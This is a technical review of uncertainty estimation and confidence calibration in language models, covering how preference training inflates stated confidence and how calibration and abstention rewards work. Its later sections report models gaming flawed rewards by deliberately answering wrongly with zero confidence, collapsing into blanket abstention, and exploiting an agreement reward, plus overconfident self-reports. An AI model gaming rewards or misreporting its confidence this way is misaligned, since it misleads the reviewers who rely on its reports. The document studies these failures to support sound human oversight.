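Whether review helps therefore depends on whether the person has information that the model lacks, which can't be inferred from the label. The user can easily clear up the film question, but nobody can predict the coin toss, even though both are aleatoric. In the running example, 300 of the 1,000 lowest-scoring outputs are wrong. Suppose 100 of those errors come from missing facts, 100 from misread requests and 100 from chance. Specialists with good references could correct the errors of fact. Asking users what they meant could correct another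 100 without taking any of the specialists' time. Review wouldn't help with the errors that come from chance.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available means of inquiry can reduce. Under this definition, ambiguity is epistemic for a chatbot that can ask a question and in effect aleatoric for one that can't. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly calls the distinction between the two kinds "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

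### Conflicting advice

Researchers disagree about what a system should do with each kind of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues recommend asking a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous. When the model lacks a fact, they recommend retrieving documents or deferring to a person, either of which may supply it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also recommend retrieval, or further training, for missing knowledge, but they recommend that the model abstain when uncertainty is aleatoric, which they regard as irreducible. *Before the Clinic* (2025), on AI in healthcare, recommends abstaining when uncertainty is epistemic, because the model's estimate is then unreliable. It treats aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that the patient needs more evaluation.

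Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what can happen next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense include underspecified requests in aleatoric uncertainty, so their rule would have a chatbot abstain on the film question even though the user could clarify it in seconds. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient again or order a test to get information the model never had. Abstaining also has less of a downside there, because a doctor can take over the decision.

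*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked clinicians how an AI system that prescribes drugs should present the cases it escalates to them. The survey described one aleatoric and one epistemic scenario without using those names, and 59.8% of respondents said the two needed fundamentally different approaches to review. In the aleatoric scenario, 71.0% preferred a summary of the competing options and 15.3% preferred that the system abstain. In the epistemic scenario, 36.9% preferred the summary and 46.9% preferred abstention. One possible reason is that a list of options is less useful when it may leave out the right ones. These preferences don't show which presentation leads to better prescriptions.

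Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose that a system first try to reduce its uncertainty by asking, searching or refining the input, and abstain only if too much remains. This approach fits the four requests best because it doesn't require anyone to label the uncertainty correctly beforehand. But it takes time, and Kirchhof and colleagues warn that users lose interest if a chatbot asks too many questions. It also depends on the system noticing that something is missing, which agents often fail to do.

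### Estimating the two kinds in language models

Training many large language models to see where they disagree is too expensive, so researchers vary the prompt instead. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this by clarifying a question in different ways.

1. A language model writes several clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might specify the United States and another France.
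2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
3. The standard formula then splits the total entropy into the average entropy within each clarified question and the disagreement between them.

If the model gives one answer with certainty for the United States and another for France, all the entropy comes from disagreement between clarifications, and the system should ask the user which country they mean. If the model is still split 50/50 between the same two answers whichever country is specified, asking the user to clarify won't help.

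Hou and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric because it comes from the question. In the formula for several models, the mathematics is the same, but disagreement is the epistemic part because the model varies instead of the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition, yet Hou and colleagues propose to reduce it by asking the user.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on ambiguous and unambiguous inputs. The AUROC in the table measures how well the method ranks the ambiguous inputs above the unambiguous ones.

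| Score | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model about ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Disagreement between clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| The same, with the datasets' own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than chance at finding ambiguous questions. The last row suggests that the main difficulty is writing good clarifications, since many ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or two Wikipedia pages.

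The method was less helpful for predicting wrong answers. Its total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.723 on Google queries, compared with 0.704 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.897 on school mathematics, compared with 0.882 for semantic entropy. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to ask the user or get help elsewhere. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), knowing that a question is ambiguous may still help to find errors, though the paper's models need training examples labelled for ambiguity. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) traces ambiguity to particular parts of the input, which could help a system choose which phrase to ask about.

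Yadkori and colleagues (2024) use iterative prompting, in which the model answers a question, then answers it again with its earlier answer in the prompt. If a question has many right answers, such as "Name a city in Britain", and the model has learned them, its probabilities should change little when one of them appears in the prompt. They are more likely to shift toward the answer in the prompt when the model lacks the knowledge. The mutual information between successive answers measures how strongly one depends on the other, and gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

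Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, change the wording of a question but keep its meaning. They convert the answers into numerical vectors and split the variance into a part between wordings, which they call epistemic, and a part within each wording, which they call aleatoric. With GPT-3.5 and twelve answers per trivia question, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.835 when all twelve came from one wording and 0.874 when they came from four. On Google queries, it rose from 0.692 with one wording to 0.720 with six. An operator who already samples repeatedly can get this improvement with little extra work beyond writing the paraphrases.

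The benefit of drawing twelve answers from six wordings instead of one depended on the model's training. On trivia, it raised the AUROC of the base version of Llama 2 only from 0.875 to 0.881. The AUROC of the chat version, which had gone through preference training, rose from 0.792 to 0.836 but remained below the base model's.

### Objections to the distinction

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the popular definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. For example, two equally credible models may be the only plausible ones left, and they may be certain of opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then as large as possible if it means disagreement between models. Some researchers instead measure it by how many models remain plausible, which makes it close to zero because only two do. Others measure how far the case is from the training data, which can't be determined from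 this example.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty can't both hold. One defines it as the mutual information in the standard formula, and the other as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Suppose a drug works either in all children or in none, with equal probability, and all the training data come from adults, whose results have no bearing on children. The mutual information for a child stays at ln 2 however many adults are added to the data, but a result from one child would reduce it to zero.

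One reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, somewhere. Young answers that reducibility then depends on where the data come from, and that in practice systems often respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. In oversight, this is a reason to ask what a particular reviewer can find out. A paediatrician who has used the drug could settle the question about children, but another specialist in adult medicine could not.

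Young also tested the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among separately trained networks. The true value was 0.368 nats, as in the 90% and 10% row of the table above. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they all learned the same averaged prediction. That prediction was well calibrated, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem. Models can therefore agree because they all lack the same information.

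Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be strongly correlated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the standard formula to twelve kinds of image classifier and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates. An operator who used these estimates to send ambiguous cases to users and knowledge gaps to experts would send many of the same cases to both.

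Mucsányi and colleagues blame the formulas, because they found that the images could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. The correlation was only 0.15 when they instead paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a measure of how far an image was from the training data. That measure was the best at detecting distorted images at the level of distortion it was tuned for, but lost its advantage at the next level. Lin and colleagues cite evidence from language models that the distinction is real, since small probes on a model's activations can separate questions that are inherently unanswerable from those that a larger model could answer.

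Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful for choosing training data and for describing roughly what a method is for, if researchers define them precisely. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms can't cover all the concepts researchers need and proposes definitions based on decisions instead. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also describes the two-way split as too crude for language models.

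Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that ambiguity is inherent in natural language, so better models won't make the whole problem disappear. A more capable model will give correct opening dates for more bridges, which leaves fewer questions for specialists to settle, but users will still have to specify which country they have in mind or what a job post is for. Users can therefore have information that the model lacks, even when it is more accurate than any expert reviewer. Uncertainty about what people want is also one of the arguments for building AI systems that accept correction.

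## How preference training distorts confidence

Most released language models go through preference training, so the second premise of the argument requires that a model still be less confident in its errors than in its correct answers after that training. Early evidence was mixed. In a brief experiment in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their RLHF model's overconfidence on three different sets of questions with a single temperature of 2.5. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86% and one of 95% to 76%. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

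OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a similar loss of calibration in a more capable model. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely after it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two charts of these results. The charts show calibration, but not whether the model still gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

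### Reward models that prefer confident answers

RLHF usually uses the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm to train the language model on scores from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that state high confidence, the language model learns to state high confidence.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favor confident answers, using pairs in which one answer was better than the other. The reward models scored each answer twice, once with a random confidence of 0 to 3 out of 10 and once with 7 to 10. The confident version consistently scored higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. On a set of commonsense questions, most confidence scores from models trained with PPO or DPO were near the top of the scale, while scores from earlier versions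 of the same models were more spread out.

The damage was smaller than this suggests. For Llama3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning, although Leng and colleagues describe PPO as worsening calibration. Accuracy rose in all nine, which brought it closer to the model's high stated confidence. That confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones even before PPO, so there was little discrimination to lose, and the AUROC averaged 0.56 both before and after.

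### Rewards for being right

Reinforcement learning can also change the probabilities of the answers themselves. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to a certain kind of yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and "yes" is right 70% of the time. Its answers are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but they would be right 70% of the time if it always answered "yes". A reward of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one therefore pushes it towards always answering "yes". Its confidence, measured by token probabilities or repeated samples, rises to 100%, while its accuracy rises only to 70%.

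Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a collapse towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. Training on preferences can have the same effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites Xiao and colleagues (2025), who use the term "preference collapse" for a model coming to ignore alternative answers that may be right.

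Developers usually limit the collapse with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *p* is the original probability of the preferred answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy on a yes-or-no question multiplies the odds of that answer by *e*^((2*p* − 1)/β). With β at 0.2, original probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95% become about 80%, 95% and 99.9%. The model is overconfident, but the probabilities stay in the same order, so recalibration can recover the original numbers. With β at 0.02, all three exceed 99.99%. The exact probabilities still differ, but ten samples would almost certainly agree on every question. A reviewer who relied on those samples could no longer tell the 60% cases from the 95% ones.

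Rewarding correctness also does nothing to keep the model's stated confidence accurate, because a right answer earns one point whether the model adds "51%" or "99%". *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to reward-based methods, including PPO and DPO, and find that training a model to imitate example answers tends to preserve calibration. Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly, as the next section describes.

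### Grading that gives "I don't know" a zero

Kalai and colleagues argue that even a well-calibrated base model will make errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage declining.

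Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and would guess right on a fifth of the others. It scores 70 if it declines those 30 questions and 76 if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

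They propose that each question state a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. With a target of 75%, an error loses three points (the paper misprints this as two). The model that guesses would score 4 instead of 76, while the one that declines would still score 70.

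This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, which is a different problem from their confidence becoming uninformative. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model failed to abstain, but an operator who compared the three answers would have seen that it was guessing.

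### Greater trust in the model's own answers

Chat models receive text in a format that marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer presented as either the user's or the model's own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They proposed all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong.

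Operators can use this finding without retraining the model, by presenting its answer as the user's when they ask the model to assess it. This lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method.

Post-training caused much more miscalibration than the chat format did. When confidence was measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, the average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained versions in the same plain format. Adding the chat format raised it to 0.22. These figures don't show how much the ranking changed.

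### Why next-token training produces calibration

Base models can be calibrated over whole meanings, even though they learn only to predict the next token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers and measured the model's confidence as the share that had the most common meaning. They argue that base models are calibrated because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its training loss.

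Suppose on a group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, such as all the ways of writing "Paris", but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each phrasing by 0.64, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to one, would lower its confidence to 60%. This would reduce the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text, by about 0.023 nats per question.

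The full argument has three steps.

1. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
2. Training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.
3. An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among meanings. It has to start shifting probability at the first token, before it has written an answer.

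Nakkiran and colleagues proved the first step. They proved weaker statements for the other two, so the whole argument is a conjecture, which they tested in more than 650 experiments. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and answered trivia, hard factual questions, and school and competition mathematics problems.

As the theory predicts, nearly all the base models were calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but on multiple-choice questions. The result also supports the first premise of the argument for targeted review. If calibrated scores vary from question to question, they must help identify errors, because answers given 90% confidence are right more often than those given 60%.

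The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, because these methods minimise a different loss. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one comparison, the base model Mistral-7B remained fairly well calibrated after being trained to imitate example answers, but became much less well calibrated after DPO.

The theory also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can make a model poorly calibrated, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working it out. On mathematics, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest majority of the samples, or less. To test the theory further, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict how a model's answers would be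 distributed. The models whose answers were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

### Evidence against blaming preference training

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead found that most of the harm to calibration came from instruction tuning, in which the base model LLaMA-7B was trained to imitate example answers. Applying RLHF afterwards had no significant further effect on the expected calibration error (ECE), even after three passes through the data.

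Training on a synthetic dataset, which another model had expanded from 175 human-written tasks, harmed calibration more than training on a more varied dataset written by volunteers. Calibration also tended to get worse with each pass through the examples. Updating only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, prevented much of the damage.

Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for RLHF, which may be why RLHF did so little harm to calibration. They trained their reward model on rankings from GPT-4 instead of from people. Their result and the Mistral-7B comparison each come from a single base model, so neither shows what share of the damage usually comes from preference training.

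The two results may be compatible. Instruction tuning minimises the same kind of loss as base training, but repeated passes through a small dataset can reduce the loss on those examples while increasing it on new questions. The theory requires a low loss on new questions, so it doesn't apply to a model overfitted in this way. Zhu and colleagues' finding that calibration got worse with more passes fits this explanation, though they didn't test it.

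### What recalibration can repair

If preference training shifts a model's confidence scores but keeps their order, recalibration can undo the shift. Reviewers who check a fixed number of the least confident answers don't need recalibration, because the order determines which answers they check. If training gives right and wrong answers the same score, no correction to the scores can separate them, and the operator needs another source of information, such as a probe.

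In the running example, 300 of the 500 errors are in the lowest-scoring 1,000 outputs. Suppose the next 3,000 outputs contain another 100 errors, and that after preference training the model gives all 4,000 the same score of 98%. Reviewers have to choose 1,000 of them at random and will find about 100 errors instead of 300. Recalibration can change the 98% to an accurate 90%, but reviewers will still find only about 100 errors.

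The miscalibration in Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model was mostly correctable, since one temperature setting restored calibration on several tasks. Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B also show no loss of discrimination on average, although discrimination was low to begin with.

Other evidence suggests that preference training does make models worse at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct. In the trivia test by Cox and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 ranked its answers less well than the base version, even when each question was asked in several wordings. The uniform answers that Liu attributes largely to preference training are also evidence of this loss. Studies by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and by Nakkiran and colleagues established that post-training harms calibration, but calibration measurements alone can't show how much of the ranking survives.

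Even a correctable shift in confidence can disrupt the review order if it differs between tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. Reviewers working through a mixed queue would spend too much time on easy problems that the model had solved and reach the harder ones too late. Correcting confidence separately for each task would help if the operator can tell which task each output belongs to.

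### Released models in 2026

The quality of stated confidence varies widely between released models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books and facts that the models could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guesses with a stated confidence of 25%, which would score 0.1875. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Developers have since released more capable models than any of the 15.

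*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) audits six somewhat newer models and is more informative about human review. The models answered 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. In one condition they received only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find those documents in a larger collection. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol differed most in how they spread their stated confidence. The table shows what a reviewer would find by checking every answer with a stated confidence below 90%.

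| Model and documents | Answers to check | Errors found | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 26 of 123 | 8 | 13 |
| Fable 5, full collection | 37 of 118 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 0 of 123 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full collection | 5 of 123 | 4 | 26 |

With only the relevant documents, checking about a fifth of Fable 5's answers would find more than half of its errors. GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, but was right only 82.9% of the time. Small differences in confidence within that range might still help rank its answers. The counts are also uncertain because there were only 41 questions and the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over formatting, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

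In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, one of them by 29 points, and were hardly more confident when right than when wrong. The leading models of July did better on both measures. But the same model can be calibrated on one task and overconfident on another, so an operator can't assume that a correction fitted to portraits will work on financial documents.

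On some tasks, stated confidence does not help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a narrow test of whether models can judge an author's age from a text, found that in five of six frontier models confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to fill gaps in proofs about equations, found widespread overconfidence, and concluded that simple confidence thresholds were unreliable for this task.

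Newer models' verdicts seem to be more consistent with their stated confidence. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and to give a confidence score with each verdict. The prompt warned them about overconfidence and told them to argue both sides first. The newer models' verdicts were almost as accurate as the best verdicts that could be derived by setting a threshold on their confidence scores. The gap in accuracy was larger for older models.

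Newer models aren't always better calibrated by default. Without the warning and the debate, calibration error rose from 8.0% in GPT-4o to 12.7% in GPT-5.4 and from 8.4% in Claude Sonnet 4 to 10.2% in Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 17.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.1% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The warning lowered the error in both old and new models, so some overconfidence depends on how the operator prompts the model.

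## Training models to report their confidence accurately

If developers reward a model only for right answers, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. They can therefore add a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is a formula that gives the model the best expected score when it states the true probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built it into a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

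*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)².

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Suppose an answer has probability *p* = 0.3 of being right. Stating a confidence *q* of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, stating 0.9 gives −0.27, and stating zero gives 0. The average reward is always highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

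The Brier score alone would not have this second property. An honest attempt with a 0.3 chance of being correct, reported with 0.3 confidence, would lose 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing. Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer still earns zero, but the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average.

Another proper scoring rule, the log score, gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. Even with a bonus of one point for being right, an honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.3 has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets 0. The deliberate error scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. A bonus of five points lowers that limit to about 2% but can't remove it, because the penalty for a right answer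 grows without bound as the stated confidence approaches zero.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

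| Training and confidence score | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
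| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, though, the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better, so a team with a fixed number of reviews would have gained nothing from RLCR. On the other datasets, RLCR was better for choosing which answers to review, but its calibration carried over less well. The average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is too large for a review threshold set in advance. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other datasets.

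Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Gaming the confidence reward

A model can learn to answer wrongly on purpose if doing so earns a higher reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards have this flaw. The test for a proper scoring rule is whether, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both earn zero. Doubling the weight on its Brier term lowers the reward for the right answer to −1, and deliberate errors then earn more on average for any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. The log score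 fails the test with any fixed bonus for right answers.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with a doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
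| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward did almost no harm on one collection of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. One reward that passed the test still reached only 33% on the easy problems of the second collection, compared with 53% for the correctness reward.

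A model can improve both its calibration and its AUROC by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence, so an operator who looked only at those metrics could miss this behaviour. Reviewers would then receive many cases that the model could have solved. Developers therefore need to compare the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model trained only to answer correctly.

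### Rewards for abstaining

Developers can score abstaining above a wrong answer instead of asking the model for a numerical confidence. The simplest scheme gives one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, whatever the user needs. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams would let the user set the threshold in the prompt, but a model trained on them in an earlier attempt ignored the target.

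*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. With a confidence target of 50%, their rewards are −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1. With a target of 90%, the rewards are −9 and 0, but these also become −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the larger penalty.

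He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The rise in accuracy shows that the model could partly tell which answers would be wrong. But the decision to abstain doesn't rank the abstained cases, so reviewers can't use it to choose which to read first.

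Abstention rewards can also teach a model to refuse everything. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5 and abstaining scores zero. A model that is right on 60% of questions would lose an average of 1.2 points per question by answering them all, so training pushes it to answer less often. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action* that, under certain conditions, this push also stops the model from answering questions it would answer well. Once the model rarely answers, training has few answers to learn from, and the penalty meant to keep it close to the original model weakens too. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs towards zero, which looks like progress. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. Che and colleagues recommend requiring an answer and a confidence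 every time, rewarding both much as RLCR does, and applying a confidence threshold only when the model is in use.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared abstention training with a separate selector, a small add-on trained to predict whether an answer is right. None of the training changes they tested in twelve reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-14B gave a consistent gain. The selector was better at telling right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779 for P(True). Averaged over two thresholds, it answered 30.9% of the questions instead of 20.2%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The selector also ranked answers better on a second dataset, but the system still scored worse than one that never answered, because the thresholds relied on calibration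 from the trivia questions.

A larger training run suggests that abstention rewards can work as one part of a full training recipe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on questions where the model abstained in some samples and gave right or wrong answers in others. Of the questions on which the model abstained at low reasoning effort, the share it answered wrongly at high effort fell from 41% before this stage to 12% afterwards.

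### Changing preference training or repairing its results

Developers can instead correct the reward model, which favours high stated confidence. Leng and colleagues trained it further on preferred and rejected answers with random confidence scores attached, so that it favoured high confidence on the preferred answers and low confidence on the rejected ones. Their alternative leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO. With *r* for the score without the stated confidence, *m* for a running average of past scores and *s* for the confidence, the reward becomes

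*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer one point above average gains 0.8 and one that is a point below loses 0.8. This reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence *s*, so the best confidence to state is always 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model's answer is likely to score above average.

Both methods mainly improved calibration. On commonsense questions, the adjusted PPO reward cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, while its AUROC stayed at 0.58. On other tasks, AUROC rose in some cases and fell in others, mostly remaining between 0.5 and 0.6. However, the methods need no answer key, and the models kept their scores on conversation tests.

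In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) recalibrated four models that had already completed preference training. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trained the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. On similar questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 6–11%. Accuracy rose slightly, and comparisons scored by other models suggested that the fine-tuned models kept the style of answer people prefer. On a dataset not used in training, fine-tuning clearly beat temperature scaling for two models but not for the other two.

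Training harder raised the accuracy of three models to 83–85% but left their ECE at 9–10%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off that begins once a model is more accurate than the best perfectly calibrated model of its kind. They did not report AUROC, so the study shows that calibration improved but not whether discrimination did.

### Rewards for agreement and for sound reasoning

Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes every time. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that targets these errors. The method samples eight answers to each question. In addition to the usual reward for being right, it rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. Semantic entropy then serves as the confidence score.

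This improved both calibration and discrimination. For three instruction-tuned models, the average ECE over four datasets fell from 0.17–0.26 to 0.11–0.13, and the average AUROC rose from 0.74–0.79 to 0.80–0.87. Three of the four datasets were not used in training. Yu and colleagues also found that RLCR had a lower AUROC than the untrained models, but they measured RLCR by the confidence stated with one answer and the untrained models by semantic entropy over 16 answers. The lower AUROC therefore doesn't show that RLCR damaged the ranking, only that sampling several answers gave a better one.

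A model can also game the agreement reward. Without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%, because wrong answers score well when they differ from one another. Even with the correctness reward, the weight on agreement rises to 1.2 by the end of training, so a wrong answer that no other sample shares earns 1.2 points, while an equally isolated right answer earns 1. The flaw did little visible harm to overall accuracy, which stayed within two percentage points of ordinary training.

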